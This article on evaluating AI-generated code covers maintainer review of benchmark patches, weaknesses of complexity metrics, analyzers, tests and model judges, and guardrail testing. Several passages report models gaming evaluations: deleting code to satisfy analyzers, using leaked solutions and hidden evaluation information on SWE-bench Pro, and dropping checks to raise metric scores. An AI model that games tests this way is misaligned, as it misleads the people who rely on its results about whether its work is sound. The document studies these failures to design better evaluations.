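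Unlike an analyzer, which applies fixed rules, a project's maintainers judge a change as a whole before they merge it (accept it into the project). In a study by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 patches written for SWE-bench by five models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, according to The Decoder. They would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the automatic tests. LeadDev, a news site for software engineers, reports that the share was between half and two-thirds, depending on the model.

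The maintainers approved only 68% of a set of human-written patches that were known to be good. METR adjusts for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% approval rate scores 50%.

A summary on daily.dev lists poor code quality, damage to unrelated code and failures of the patch's main function among the reasons for rejection. The last two are functional faults that the tests missed, so the overall rejection rate is only an upper limit on how often maintainers rejected working patches for their quality. METR does not claim that the models cannot pass such a review.

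A newer benchmark, FrontierCode, tests whether patches are fit to merge. In June 2026, AI Beat reported that Claude Opus 4.8 led with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks and 51.8% on a larger set of 150. These low scores may reflect the difficulty of the tasks as much as untidy code.

### A firm that doubled its output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set its developers the goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before it enters the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Because the firm had publicly named one number as its measure of success, it is the closest everyday case to optimising a proxy.

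| Measure | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |
| Pull requests with a human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests got larger, which suggests that developers didn't game the target by splitting work into smaller pieces. They also didn't reach it just by working longer. The main estimate, which compares each developer with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, is that AI increased output 1.46-fold. The rest of the doubling came from company-wide changes, some of which may also have been due to AI.

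The merge rate fell by six points, which He, Agarwal and colleagues treat as essentially flat. After they allowed for the author, month and size of each change, pull requests labelled as AI-written were as likely to be merged as others. But each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests, and the share with any human review had fallen by 21 points, so a steady merge rate doesn't establish that the code would have met the earlier standard.

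Human review may have declined elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. About 80% of those without traceable AI use were reviewed, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with it. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that it came mainly from a few prolific people.

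### What a flat revert rate can show

A revert undoes a change after it has been merged, often because it broke something. At the company with the doubling target, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. Developers who merged an AI-written change were also no more likely, in the following week or two, to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the codebase. Both measures should have risen if weaker review had let through many changes that failed quickly and visibly, so these results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in how well the code worked.

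The share of changes that are reverted can stay flat while the number of failures grows. If a team merges 1,000 changes and reverts 20, then merges 2,000 and reverts 40, the rate is 2% both times, but twice as many faulty changes have reached the product. At the company, reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold and all pull requests about 1.8-fold. Bug-fix pull requests rose 2.6-fold, but He, Agarwal and colleagues could not tell whether these repaired old faults or new ones.

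Revert counts also leave out damage that emerges slowly. Nobody would revert the shop page for its repeated blue, even when the colours have to change. Teams also often fix security faults with a new patch instead of a revert, and code merged near the end of the study had little time to cause problems.

A better test of maintainability is to have other developers extend the code. He, Agarwal and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which developers did this, and code written with AI help was no less maintainable. Newer models may also do better than those in the Cursor study. Kadam found that maintainability and security improved with capability across 13 current models, though speed did not. But on SusVibes, a set of security-sensitive tasks from real projects, the leading agents wrote code that worked but was insecure in about four out of ten cases.

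## How far scores for each dimension can be trusted

A reported trade-off between appearance and code quality may come from a faulty measure of either. Every common measure makes errors, and a generator optimised to raise the score can exploit them.

### Complexity metrics and the length of code

This short Python function sets a shop's delivery charge:

```python
def delivery_charge(weight, express):
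    if weight > 20:
        return 30
    if express:
        return 15
    return 5
```

The cyclomatic complexity of a function is the number of decisions in it plus one. This function has two decisions, so its complexity is 3, one for each possible route through the code.

The Maintainability Index combines the complexity C with the number of lines L and the Halstead volume V, which grows with the number and variety of symbols in the code. A common version, scaled so that 100 is the best score, is

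MI = 100 × (171 − 5.2·ln V − 0.23·C − 16.2·ln L) / 171

Tools count symbols in different ways, but V is about 38 for the body of this function, which gives an index of 72. A programmer could replace the five lines of the body with one:

```python
    return 30 if weight > 20 else 15 if express else 5
```

The complexity is still 3 and the index rises to 83, although many readers would find this version harder to follow. In this formula, doubling the complexity from 3 to 6 lowers the index by only 0.4 points, while halving the number of lines raises it by 6.6.

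Neither metric depends on how clear the names are, so renaming "weight" to "x" would not change either score. Adding a check that rejects negative weights would make both scores worse, because it adds a decision and more lines. A generator optimised for either score could therefore improve it by deleting such checks. It could also lower the average complexity by splitting one function into several, even if readers then had to jump between them.

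Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, examined these metrics on 787,562 functions that people had written in Python, Java and C, and on versions that three AI assistants wrote from the functions' descriptions. The AI versions had roughly half the lines and half the cyclomatic complexity. Once the researchers controlled for size, the complexity metrics provided little information. Low complexity in AI-generated code may simply mean that the code is short, perhaps because it leaves out error handling.

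Researchers still widely use complexity and structural metrics. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a review, found them in nine studies, often as stand-ins for understandability and maintainability. A newer metric, Cognitive Complexity, gives extra weight to nested decisions. According to Kadam, a meta-analysis of about 24,000 ratings of 427 pieces of code found that this metric correlates with how long people take to understand code and how hard they find it, but results were mixed on whether it correlates with how correctly they understand the code.

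### Analyzers that disagree about the same programs

Kadam reports that in the study of FDSP, a loop that repairs security faults, the analyzer Bandit flagged 28% to 46% of the generated programs, while another analyzer, CodeQL, flagged 9.1% to 17% of the same programs. A study that used only Bandit could therefore report three times as many insecure programs as one that used only CodeQL. The lower figure may be an undercount, because analyzers miss real faults. In another study in Kadam's review, CodeQL detected only 27 of 120 manually confirmed Java vulnerabilities. False alarms are also common. An analyzer for C and C++ gave warnings on 52% of the commits that had contributed to real vulnerabilities, but at least 76% of its warnings were irrelevant.

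A single rule can also account for much of the total number of issues. Improta and colleagues found 429,247 issues in the human Python functions and 185,110 in the versions by OpenAI's model. Of the human issues, 202,259 came from a rule against using the internal parts of a class from outside it, which programmers on mature projects often do on purpose. Without that rule, the human total is about 227,000, much closer to the model's.

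Broken code can look safe because an analyzer can't read it. Semgrep flagged 6.7% of Qwen2.5-Coder's C functions as vulnerable, compared with 8.9% of human-written ones. But 16% of Qwen's functions were empty or had invalid syntax, compared with 4% of the human-written ones. If Semgrep flagged none of these broken functions, excluding them raises the rates to 8.0% for Qwen and 9.3% for humans, which removes over a third of Qwen's apparent advantage. Models in refinement loops and training runs have exploited similar gaps by deleting code or writing faults that no rule covers.

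### What tests and attacks leave out

Tests give more direct evidence of correctness because they run the program, but they cover only the inputs that somebody chose. HumanEval+ has 80 times as many tests as the original HumanEval. According to Kadam, the extra tests lowered models' scores by up to 28.9% and changed their ranking.

Tests can also reject correct programs. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed and found faulty tests of this kind in at least 59.4% of them. An independent judge disputed the verdict in 1.4% of runs on DeepSWE, whose creators wrote the checks by hand, and in 32.4% of runs on SWE-bench Pro, which inherited its tests from existing projects. A generator can also pass tests by finding the answers. An audit of SWE-bench Pro found models using leaked solutions and hidden information about the evaluation, and their scores fell substantially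 once the auditors removed these.

An evaluator can test security by running an exploit, which is an attack on the working program. A successful attack shows that the program is vulnerable, but a failed one rules out only that attack. An empty program withstands every attack, so the benchmarks CWEval and BaxBench also count how many programs are both secure and working. Kadam reports that many methods for making code secure cut the original model's performance on a joint measure of this kind by more than half.

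Speed tests need to give the program enough work to do. Le and colleagues, whom Kadam cites, ran solutions to 1,538 benchmark tasks 30 times each. Only 6.11% of the solutions the benchmarks presented as fast were significantly faster than the ordinary ones. In another study, running time varied by 12% between runs, while the number of instructions the processor executed varied by 0.03%.

### Readability according to people and models

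Developers who maintain code often disagree about how readable it is. In *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024), 390 programmers labelled 120 pieces of AI-generated Java code, and their ratings didn't always agree even though they had guidance on what to look for. In earlier studies, individual people's ratings had a correlation of around 0.5 with the average rating.

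*Personalized Code Readability Assessment* found that up to a third of the evaluations in existing sets of ratings were self-contradictory. *Multilingual Code Evaluation with LLM as a Judge* (2026) attributes such conflicts to ambiguous guidelines. Using more raters averages out random disagreement but not preferences that most raters share, and training can exploit those shared preferences. Singhal and colleagues, whom Kadam cites, found that gains in reward from training on human preferences came largely from longer answers.

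Model judges are cheaper and often more consistent, but consistent scores aren't necessarily accurate. Ouédraogo and colleagues tested model judges on the CoReEval benchmark in *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models* (2025). According to Kadam, the judges' readability scores correlated with human ratings at 0.25 in Java and 0.02 in Python, which means they account for about 6% of the variation in the ratings in Java and practically none in Python. Noise in the human ratings limits how well any judge can do, but it can't fully explain the Java result, because an older readability model based on measurable features of the code reached 0.31.

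A judge can also agree perfectly with another instrument without being useful. In *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025), nine language models agreed with a readability classifier on every piece of original code. But the classifier had labelled every piece readable, so a judge that always answered "readable" would have agreed with it too. *Back to the Future* (2026) describes a more demanding test, in which researchers make code less readable and check whether the score falls.

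### How one score leaks into another

A judge that likes the look of a page may also rate its code generously, an error known as the halo effect. Suppose that a revision really improves appearance by 2 points and lowers code quality by 1, and that half of any change in appearance leaks into the code score. The reported change in code quality is then

−1 + ½ × 2 = 0

and the trade-off disappears from the results.

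A judge's preference for length or polish can have the opposite effect, leading a study to report a trade-off that doesn't exist. If a revision improves the layout and replaces 200 repetitive, heavily commented lines with 80 clear ones, both dimensions have improved, but a judge that associates long code and many comments with quality may still lower the code score. The nine models in the 2025 study gave their highest scores to the two classes with the most documentation. Those classes may have been better, so this result alone doesn't prove a bias.

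Stronger evidence comes from experiments that change one thing at a time. Kadam cites one by Moon and colleagues in which superficial edits, such as renaming variables or adding comments, shifted the scores of every judge tested. Names and comments affect readability but not whether a program works, so a correctness score that changes with them reflects another dimension as well.

The two shop pages with identical screenshots would make a similar test. A sound judge would give them equal scores for appearance and different scores for code. If someone then made the colours clash but left the structure alone, only the appearance score should fall.

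Correlations are a weaker check, because a capable generator may do well on both appearance and code without any leakage. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024), which concerns explanations of AI models rather than code, compares every measure with every other. Measures of the same quality should correlate strongly, and measures of different qualities only weakly. Correlations between the faithfulness and readability measures were 0.3 or less.

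### Did separate scores make the web-page judge better?

Sansford and colleagues had reason to worry about leakage, and their judge scored the screenshot and the code in separate calls. They compared this judge with one that received both together and gave one overall score. The comparison used 200 pairs of WebDev Arena pages for which a human voter had a clear preference.

| Judge | Agreed with the voter | Scored the pages equally | Disagreed | Agreement when it made a choice |
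|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 48.5% | 28.5% | 23.0% | 68% |
| Average of four scores | 69.5% | 8.5% | 22.0% | 76% |

Sansford and colleagues describe this as a 43.3% increase in agreement, but most of it came from breaking ties. Agreements rose from 97 to 139 pairs and ties fell from 57 to 17, while disagreements only fell from 46 to 44. The judge with four scores was still better at predicting votes, since breaking those 40 ties at random should have added about 20 disagreements.

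The experiment doesn't show that separating the dimensions caused the improvement, because averaging four scores could also have caused it. An average of four whole-number scores from 1 to 10 has 37 possible values, while a single score has only 10, so ties become rarer. Averaging also cancels out some of the random error. To find out how much of the gain came from averaging, the researchers could have asked for the overall score four times and averaged the answers.

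The votes may not reflect the code at all, so they can't validate the code-quality score. Each vote is a single judgement of whole pages, so the average of the four scores could predict the votes well even if the code-quality score were mostly noise.

The votes are a rough standard even for overall quality. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) had two experts use both pages in 100 pairs from the same collection. Where there were no ties, the experts agreed with each other 91.3% of the time but with the original votes only 77.4% of the time. The paper therefore built a benchmark of 654 pairs that experts labelled afresh, using a checklist for each request. When ties were counted as a possible answer, human evaluators matched these labels 84.56% of the time. The best model judge, GPT-4.1, matched them 70.34% of the time when it compared two pages directly and 60.86% when it scored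 each page separately, as the judge in the refinement experiment did.

Li and colleagues also varied what the judges received. GPT-4.1's agreement was 60.55% when it saw only the screenshots, 69.57% when it saw only the code, and 70.34% when it saw both. The code describes the page's text, layout and functions, including things that a screenshot of the opening view can't show, so this result doesn't mean that the experts cared mostly about tidy code.

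Separate calls cannot fully prevent leakage between scores, because a judge that reads only the code can still infer that a page has more features or a better design, and may raise the code-quality score for that reason. The judge also scored code quality in the same call as how well the code did its task. Both scores rose for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, so some of the apparent gain in code quality could be leakage from the task score.

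The weakest generator's code-quality score fell while its task score from the code rose. Leakage between the two scores is a poor explanation for the fall, because it would have pushed the code-quality score up. The true loss may therefore have been larger than reported. But a bias against longer or more complicated pages could still have caused some of the fall.

*WebDevJudge* reports other errors that could affect the scores. The three judges tested with the order of two pages swapped kept the same verdict in only 83% to 90% of cases. Flipped verdicts were no more likely than consistent ones to involve pages of equal quality. Judges also took requirements too literally. When a request called for a rating row labelled "Demonstration", one judge rejected a page whose equivalent row said "Presentation".

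It is hard to judge from the code alone whether a function works. On 502 separate checks, GPT-4.1 read the code and approved 90% of the tasks that a page could perform, but only 72.1% of the tasks it approved were feasible. An agent that operated the pages was right in 82.4% of its approvals but approved only 70.3% of the feasible tasks, partly because it sometimes failed to navigate the page. Both were 75.1% accurate overall.

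### Why a weak correlation doesn't rule out a trade-off

Some studies test whether quality dimensions are separate by comparing their scores across many solutions. *COMPASS* (Meaden, Jarosz and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 50 programming contest problems, with 64 attempts at each. It measured correctness by the share of tests passed, efficiency by performance on large inputs under time limits, and quality with CodeScene, a commercial static analyzer.

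| Solutions by | Correctness and efficiency | Correctness and quality | Efficiency and quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three models | 0.655 | 0.089 | 0.022 |
| O4-Mini-High | 0.809 | −0.014 | 0.005 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.655 | 0.067 | 0.224 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.503 | 0.359 | 0.165 |

Meaden and colleagues conclude that code quality is a distinct dimension, and that testing correctness can't replace measuring it. However, the models' average quality scores all lay between 89.2 and 93.2 out of 100. If CodeScene gives almost every short contest program a similar score, the scores vary too little to show much correlation with any other measure.

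Combining the models also hides some of the relationship between correctness and code quality. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest average correctness but a higher quality score than O4-Mini-High, which had the highest correctness. Such differences between models lower the combined correlation, even though Claude's correct solutions tended to have better code than its incorrect ones.

*Benchmarking the Titans* (2026) reports an even smaller correlation, 0.075, between correctness and a composite quality score for 340 C# solutions, although correctness is one of the composite's five components. If all five varied independently, by equal amounts and with equal weight, the correlation would be about 0.45. The reported value is much lower, so at least one of these conditions must be false. For example, other components may have tended to fall when correctness rose, or correctness scores may have barely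 varied.

However, the correlation across models between readability and correctness scores was above 0.85 in *Beyond Correctness* (2024). Stronger models tend to do better on both, even if a given model's correct solutions aren't much tidier than its incorrect ones.

None of these correlations predicts what happens when a critic asks for revisions. Suppose that speed and tidiness scores are uncorrelated across the first drafts of 100 programs, and that a request for speed then makes every program 2 points faster and 1 point less tidy. The correlation across the revised programs is still zero, even though every program lost tidiness as it gained speed, because changing every score on a dimension by the same amount doesn't affect the correlation.

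Correlations are more informative about best-of-n sampling, which only picks from existing drafts. If speed and tidiness are unrelated among drafts for the same problem, picking the fastest draft shouldn't make the code less tidy on average. The *COMPASS* correlations combine different problems, so they aren't quite a test of this either. However, Meaden and colleagues also varied the prompt, in one version telling the models to put efficiency first. Comparing quality scores under that prompt with those under the neutral prompt is a more direct test of a trade-off.

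### Asking for a change

Requesting a change and measuring how well it goes tests maintainability more directly than any of these scores. Wang, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *MaintainCoder*, define the maintenance cost of a program as the expected effort of all its future changes, with later changes counting for less. Nobody can measure that, so they estimate it from the first change:

M(C₀) ≈ average of M(C₀ → C₁) over several possible changes

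Here C₀ is the original program, C₁ is a changed version, and M(C₀ → C₁) is the effort of turning C₀ into C₁.

MaintainBench has more than 500 Python tasks based on existing programming problems. Each asks for one of four kinds of change: a new function, a different interface, a different data structure, or better error handling. A generator first solves the original problem. A fixed model, such as GPT-4o-mini, then changes the program, and tests check the result. The benchmark also records how many lines changed and how much of the program's structure survived.

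These results cover one group of tasks, in which every method used GPT-4o-mini to write the original program. MaintainCoder, the researchers' own system, plans the structure before it writes code. AgentCoder and MapCoder are earlier systems that divide the programming among several agents. The pass rate is the share of tasks on which at least one of five attempts at the change succeeded.

| Method | Maintainability Index | Cyclomatic complexity | Passed after the change | Lines changed | Lines changed, relative to original |
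|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 63.3 | 5.10 | 35.5% | 17.0 | 140% |
| AgentCoder | 63.3 | 5.81 | 21.0% | 20.1 | 66% |
| MapCoder | 67.8 | 5.98 | 30.5% | 19.2 | 74% |
| MaintainCoder | 69.5 | 2.75 | 50.5% | 19.0 | 29% |

The structural metrics did not reliably predict whether changes to the programs would succeed. AgentCoder's programs had the same Maintainability Index as the single model's, but far fewer changes to them succeeded. MapCoder's programs scored better than the single model's on the index but worse on complexity, and changes to them succeeded somewhat less often.

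Wang and colleagues prefer the relative number of changed lines to the absolute number, because good restructuring can make a program longer. But a generator could lower the relative number just by padding its programs. Judging from the table, the single model's original programs had about 12 lines and MaintainCoder's about 65. MaintainCoder's programs needed slightly more changed lines, but their percentage is lower because they were longer.

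The pass rate is harder to inflate, although it partly reflects whether the program worked before the changes. MaintainCoder solved 48% of the original problems and the single model solved 44%, but this difference is too small to explain the 15-point gap after the changes. When both used the stronger model DeepSeek-V3, MaintainCoder's advantage shrank to 3 points on these tasks but was 11 to 15 points on two sets of harder contest problems. Counting only programs that had passed their original tests would separate maintainability from correctness more clearly.

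It also matters whether a person or a model makes the change. *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* (2026) examines whether people and models find the same code understandable, and warns that code a model understands may confuse a person. Badly organised code did not obviously hinder the agents that Orlanski and colleagues tested, so a change test in which a model makes the change may underestimate how much such code would hinder a human team.

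The result also depends on which changes the evaluator requests. A new heading takes one edit on either version of the shop page, so that request would not distinguish them, but a request for a new shade of blue would. The evaluator could then count any copies of the old shade that the maintainer missed. If developers know the list of changes in advance, they can train a generator to prepare for those and neglect the rest, so the evaluator has to keep the requests secret until the pages are finished.

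## Measuring side effects on several dimensions at once

Most studies of generated code could not have found side effects on other qualities, because they measured only the quality they aimed to improve and, usually, correctness. Of the 628 studies in Kadam's review, 526 (84%) tested whether the code worked, but only 70 (11%) measured any other quality. That share was low for every type of technique, from 6% for self-critique to 13% for prompting and for teams of agents.

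Even correctness often goes unreported when the target improves. Of 561 reported improvements in the target, 161 came without any result for correctness. A language model extracted these results, and Kadam estimates from a second coder's disagreements that the true count could be anywhere from 83 to 225 instead of 161. The side effects of most techniques are therefore unknown and could be large.

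### Dimensions and tolerated losses

Before running anything, an evaluator should list the dimensions to measure. Online companies do this for A/B tests, in which some randomly chosen users get a changed version of a product and others keep the old one. A change that improves one team's metrics can harm another's, so companies also track guardrail metrics, which the change isn't meant to improve but must not worsen by much. Airbnb, for example, built a system that flags such harm before a team launches a change. One of the system's checks flags any metric that falls by more than a set percentage (InfoQ, 2021).

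*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes Spotify's rules, which divide metrics into four kinds. In the paper's example, a team wants users to listen to more music. The last column adds possible equivalents for a test of a visual critic.

| Kind of metric | Example at Spotify | Equivalent for a visual critic |
|---|---|---|
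| Success: should improve | Minutes of music played | Appearance |
| Guardrail: may fall only by a set amount | Minutes of podcasts played | Maintainability |
| Deterioration: should not get worse | Share of users with a crash | Share of pages with script errors |
| Quality: shows whether the experiment is valid | Whether the two groups have the planned sizes | Whether every version of every page has a score |

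The validity check matters because a badly broken page may get no score. If such pages drop out of the results, the damage can raise the average.

Whoever builds the critic should not choose which other dimensions to report. Microsoft's experimentation team recommends computing a core set of metrics in every experiment on a product, whichever feature it tests. Spotify requires certain guardrail metrics in experiments on its mobile home screen, where 58 teams ran 520 experiments in 2025, so that no team can leave one out by accident.

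The evaluator also sets a non-inferiority margin for each guardrail, which is the largest loss they will tolerate. The idea comes from clinical trials. Stitch Fix's *Suffering from a Non-inferiority Complex?* (2019) explains that a new drug may be cheaper or easier to store than the old one, so researchers test whether it is no worse than the old one by more than a margin they fixed beforehand. An evaluator who picks the margin after seeing the results can always find one that the results satisfy. Spotify warns that a loose margin lets harmful changes through, and that a tight one blocks most experiments and tempts teams to remove the guardrail.

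A loss of 0.25 points on a ten-point maintainability scale is harder to interpret than a margin of 1% on crashes. The evaluator can calibrate the scale by damaging some pages on purpose, for example by replacing a named colour with 30 separate copies of its value, and seeing how far the score drops. If it drops by half a point, a margin of 0.25 allows roughly half as much damage.

### Comparisons that separate the causes

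Next, the evaluator has the generator write one first draft for each task and compares each revision with its own first draft. Some tasks lead to tidier pages than others, whatever the critic does, and this pairing removes most of that variation. Suppose maintainability scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points among both first drafts and revisions, and the two scores for the same task have a correlation of 0.68. The paired differences then have a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Comparing the drafts of some tasks with the revisions of others would require about three times as many pages in each group for the same precision.

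Each first draft then goes through several treatments, or arms:

- Revision with the visual critic measures the total effect of the feedback.
- Revision without a critic measures what rewriting does by itself. The prompt should ask only for a revised page, because a request for better code would also target maintainability.
- Revision with a maintainability critic shows whether the generator can improve its code when someone asks for it.
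- Revision with both critics shows whether the generator can keep the visual gain without the loss.
- Best-of-n sampling shows whether revision does better than extra drafts. The ranker should use the same visual criterion as the critic, so that the arms differ in how they use the signal and not in the signal itself.

The arms should have equal budgets, but a budget can be measured in model calls, tokens or money. In the loop that Sansford and colleagues tested, each round takes three calls, so a first draft and three rounds take ten calls, the same as ten drafts. But they report that three rounds with Distill-Qwen-14B used 45,808 tokens per task, compared with 2,571 for a first draft, so the same number of tokens would produce almost 18 drafts. For Sonnet 4.5, the equivalent is about 20. Matching the arms by calls would therefore give best-of-n sampling roughly half the tokens that the loop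 gets. Matching them by price would give a third number of drafts whenever the critic is a more expensive model than the generator.

The evaluator should score every round's version, including those the loop discards, and choose the main comparison in advance. Kadam's results with best-of-n sampling show why the choice of comparison matters. The share of Claude Opus 5.5's programs that both worked and were secure on the CWEval benchmark was 74.9% with one call, 78.2% with four, 74.4% with eight and 86.3% with 16. Only the rise at 16 calls was larger than the margin of error. An evaluator who had measured only four and eight calls might have reported a decline.

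### Scores for all pages and for working pages

Each dimension needs at least one measure that wasn't used in the feedback. For example, if a maintainability critic uses an analyzer's warnings, the evaluator could measure how long programmers take to make a change. The people or models that score the pages shouldn't be told which experimental arm each page came from.

The evaluator then reports quality twice, once for all pages and once for those that work. In this invented example, a loop revises 100 pages, and a tool scores their maintainability from 1 to 10:

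| | Working pages | Their average score | Broken pages | Their average score | Average of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First drafts | 80 | 6.0 | 20 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| After revision | 60 | 5.8 | 40 | 8.0 | 6.7 |

The average tidiness score across all pages rises by almost a point, although 20 fewer pages work and those that still work are slightly less tidy. The broken pages score well because the revisions deleted most of their code. Similarly, in one of the studies Kadam reviewed, deleted code got a perfect maintainability score. He recommends reporting one average for all outputs and another for the correct ones, but acknowledges that his own maintainability scores include only the first.

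The average for working pages can mislead too. If the revisions mostly break complicated pages, the simple ones that remain may already have been tidier, so the average rises even though no page has improved. Comparing only pages that worked both before and after revision avoids this. But that comparison leaves out the pages the loop broke or repaired, so the evaluator also has to report how many there were.

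### The cross-effect table

The results fit in a table with one row for each kind of feedback and one column for each dimension. The figures below are invented. They show the average change from the first draft over 600 tasks, with 95% intervals of about ±0.1 points for scores and ±2 percentage points for shares.

| Feedback | Appearance (1–10) | Maintainability (1–10) | Pages that work | Pages readable at 320 pixels |
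|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision without a critic | +0.08 | −0.02 | −1 | 0 |
| Visual critic | +0.94 | −0.16 | −1 | −6 |
| Maintainability critic | +0.03 | +0.41 | 0 | +1 |
| Both critics | +0.90 | +0.22 | 0 | −5 |
| Best-of-n, ranked by appearance | +0.55 | +0.05 | +1 | +1 |

Rewriting without a critic barely changed anything, so the visual criticism must have caused the loss of maintainability. With both critics, the pages kept nearly all of the visual gain and their code improved, so this generator could have avoided the loss. The layout still got worse on narrow screens, because neither critic checked it there. Best-of-n sampling gave a smaller visual gain without any clear harm, so a user who cares about layout on phones might prefer it.

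Appearance scores differ by 0.04 points between the arm with only the visual critic and the arm with both critics. To judge whether this difference is real, the evaluator needs an interval for the page-by-page differences between the two arms, because their separate intervals against the first draft can overlap even when one arm is reliably better.

Kadam built such a table for code. Each cell below shows how many of a technique's results were clearly better and how many were clearly worse than the alternative's, across four models and several measures per dimension. Every technique used up to four calls per task. The one that adds a request for good code used them to write four drafts and kept the best.

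| Technique | Compared with | Correctness (15 results) | Maintainability (16) | Speed (12) | Security (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyzer loop | Single attempt | 1 better, 4 worse | 12 better, 1 worse | 1 better, 2 worse | 10 better, 0 worse |
| | Best of four | 0 better, 3 worse | 9 better, 5 worse | 2 better, 2 worse | 8 better, 0 worse |
| Request for good code | Single attempt | 2 better, 0 worse | 6 better, 1 worse | 0 better, 3 worse | 4 better, 1 worse |
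| | Best of four | 2 better, 1 worse | 0 better, 13 worse | 3 better, 2 worse | 0 better, 12 worse |

Asking for good code seems to improve maintainability compared with a single attempt, but it does worse than plain best-of-four sampling in 13 of 16 results. Without the sampling arm, an evaluator would have credited the instruction with the effect of the extra drafts.

Counts like these don't show the size of an effect, and they depend on how precise each measure is. Kadam's margin of error for correctness was 1.4 to 4.6 points on HumanEval+ but 5.7 to 6.3 points on the new programming contests. A real loss of five points would therefore usually count as clearly worse on HumanEval+ but as no clear difference on the contests. Average changes reported with their intervals avoid both problems but need a larger table.

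### Showing harm and showing safety

Whether maintainability fell at all is a different question from whether it fell by more than the evaluator can tolerate. Suppose that the visual critic lowers it by 0.16 points on average, that the paired differences have a standard deviation of 1.2, and that the evaluator set a margin of 0.25. The 95% interval for the average change is

−0.16 ± 1.96 × 1.2 / √n

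where n is the number of tasks.

| Tasks | 95% interval | Does it show a loss? | Does it show that the loss is below 0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −0.33 to +0.01 | No | No |
| 600 | −0.26 to −0.06 | Yes | No |
| 2,000 | −0.21 to −0.11 | Yes | Yes |

With 200 tasks, the evaluator could truthfully report no significant change in maintainability, but the data are compatible with both no change and a loss of 0.33, well beyond the margin the evaluator would accept. With 600 tasks, there is clearly some loss, and it may exceed that margin. With 2,000 tasks, a loss is certain, but it is within the margin.

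An ordinary test for harm cannot show that a change is safe, because a change passes whenever the test fails to find evidence of harm. Spotify's *Lesson 1*, a guide to guardrail metrics, gives the example of a change that lowers purchases per visitor by 0.2%, with an interval from −0.7% to +0.3%. This change passes a test for harm because the interval includes zero. A non-inferiority test starts from the hypothesis that the loss is at least as large as a set margin, the limit on acceptable loss. The evaluator rejects that hypothesis only if the whole interval lies on the safe side of the margin. The change in purchases would fail with a margin of 0.5% and pass with a margin of 1%.

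The evaluator must also fix the confidence level in advance. With 600 tasks, the lower end of the 95% interval is −0.256, which falls just outside the margin of 0.25. Some evaluators use a 90% interval because only losses matter in this test. Its lower end would be −0.241, which is within the margin.

The number of tasks needed depends mostly on the gap between the margin and the true loss. If the critic does no harm, about 180 tasks give an 80% chance of showing that any loss is below 0.25. If the true loss is 0.16, about 1,400 tasks are needed for the same chance. An evaluator without that many tasks can still run the simpler test for harm. Spotify's *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics* recommends that teams start with such tests, which need no extra users, because they are better than no guardrails.

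### Testing several dimensions

Testing several dimensions makes at least one false result more likely, but the right correction depends on how the results will be used to make a decision. Schultzberg and colleagues prove that if a change must pass every guardrail, the tests don't need a stricter significance level. Suppose the critic really lowers maintainability by more than the margin. It can be approved only if the maintainability test gives a false pass, and adding other tests doesn't change the probability of that error.

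The opposite mistake, rejecting a harmless critic, does become more likely, because one unlucky result is enough to block it. If each of four unrelated guardrails has an 80% chance of passing a harmless critic, the chance that all four do is only 41%. Schultzberg and colleagues propose dividing the tolerated risk of this mistake among the tests. To keep the total at 20%, each guardrail may have a 5% risk, so it must have a 95% chance of passing a harmless critic. In the example with no true loss, this raises the number of tasks needed from about 180 to 300.

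Searching for any effect calls for a stricter significance level. The invented cross-effect table has 20 cells, so even if no feedback had any effect, about one cell would look significant at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.25% here. The loss of 0.16 over 600 tasks is still significant, because a difference that large would arise by chance only about 0.1% of the time. An evaluator who tries five measures of appearance and claims success if any of them improves also needs the correction.

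The Bonferroni correction becomes very strict in large tables. Kadam instead used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of reported findings that are false. His 1,272 comparisons with best-of-n sampling showed 536 clear differences, and 494 of them remained after he applied this procedure.

### A composite can rise while code quality falls

A composite score avoids multiple tests by combining the dimensions before any comparison. In the web-page experiment, the weakest generator's score for visual task accomplishment rose by 0.943 points and its code quality fell by 0.159. If w is the weight of code quality in a composite of these two scores, the composite changes by

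(1 − w) × 0.943 − w × 0.159

With equal weights, the composite score rises by 0.39. It falls only if the weight on code quality, w, is more than 0.943 / (0.943 + 0.159), or about 86%, which means valuing a point of code quality more than about six times as much as a visual point. If evaluators publish this threshold with the composite, readers can decide whether they agree with the verdict.

Somebody has to choose the weights, and Sun and colleagues found that researchers and practitioners have different priorities. The person who will maintain a page may also give its code more weight than the client who pays for it would. Rescaling a score also changes its weight, as it does when a training procedure adds rewards together.

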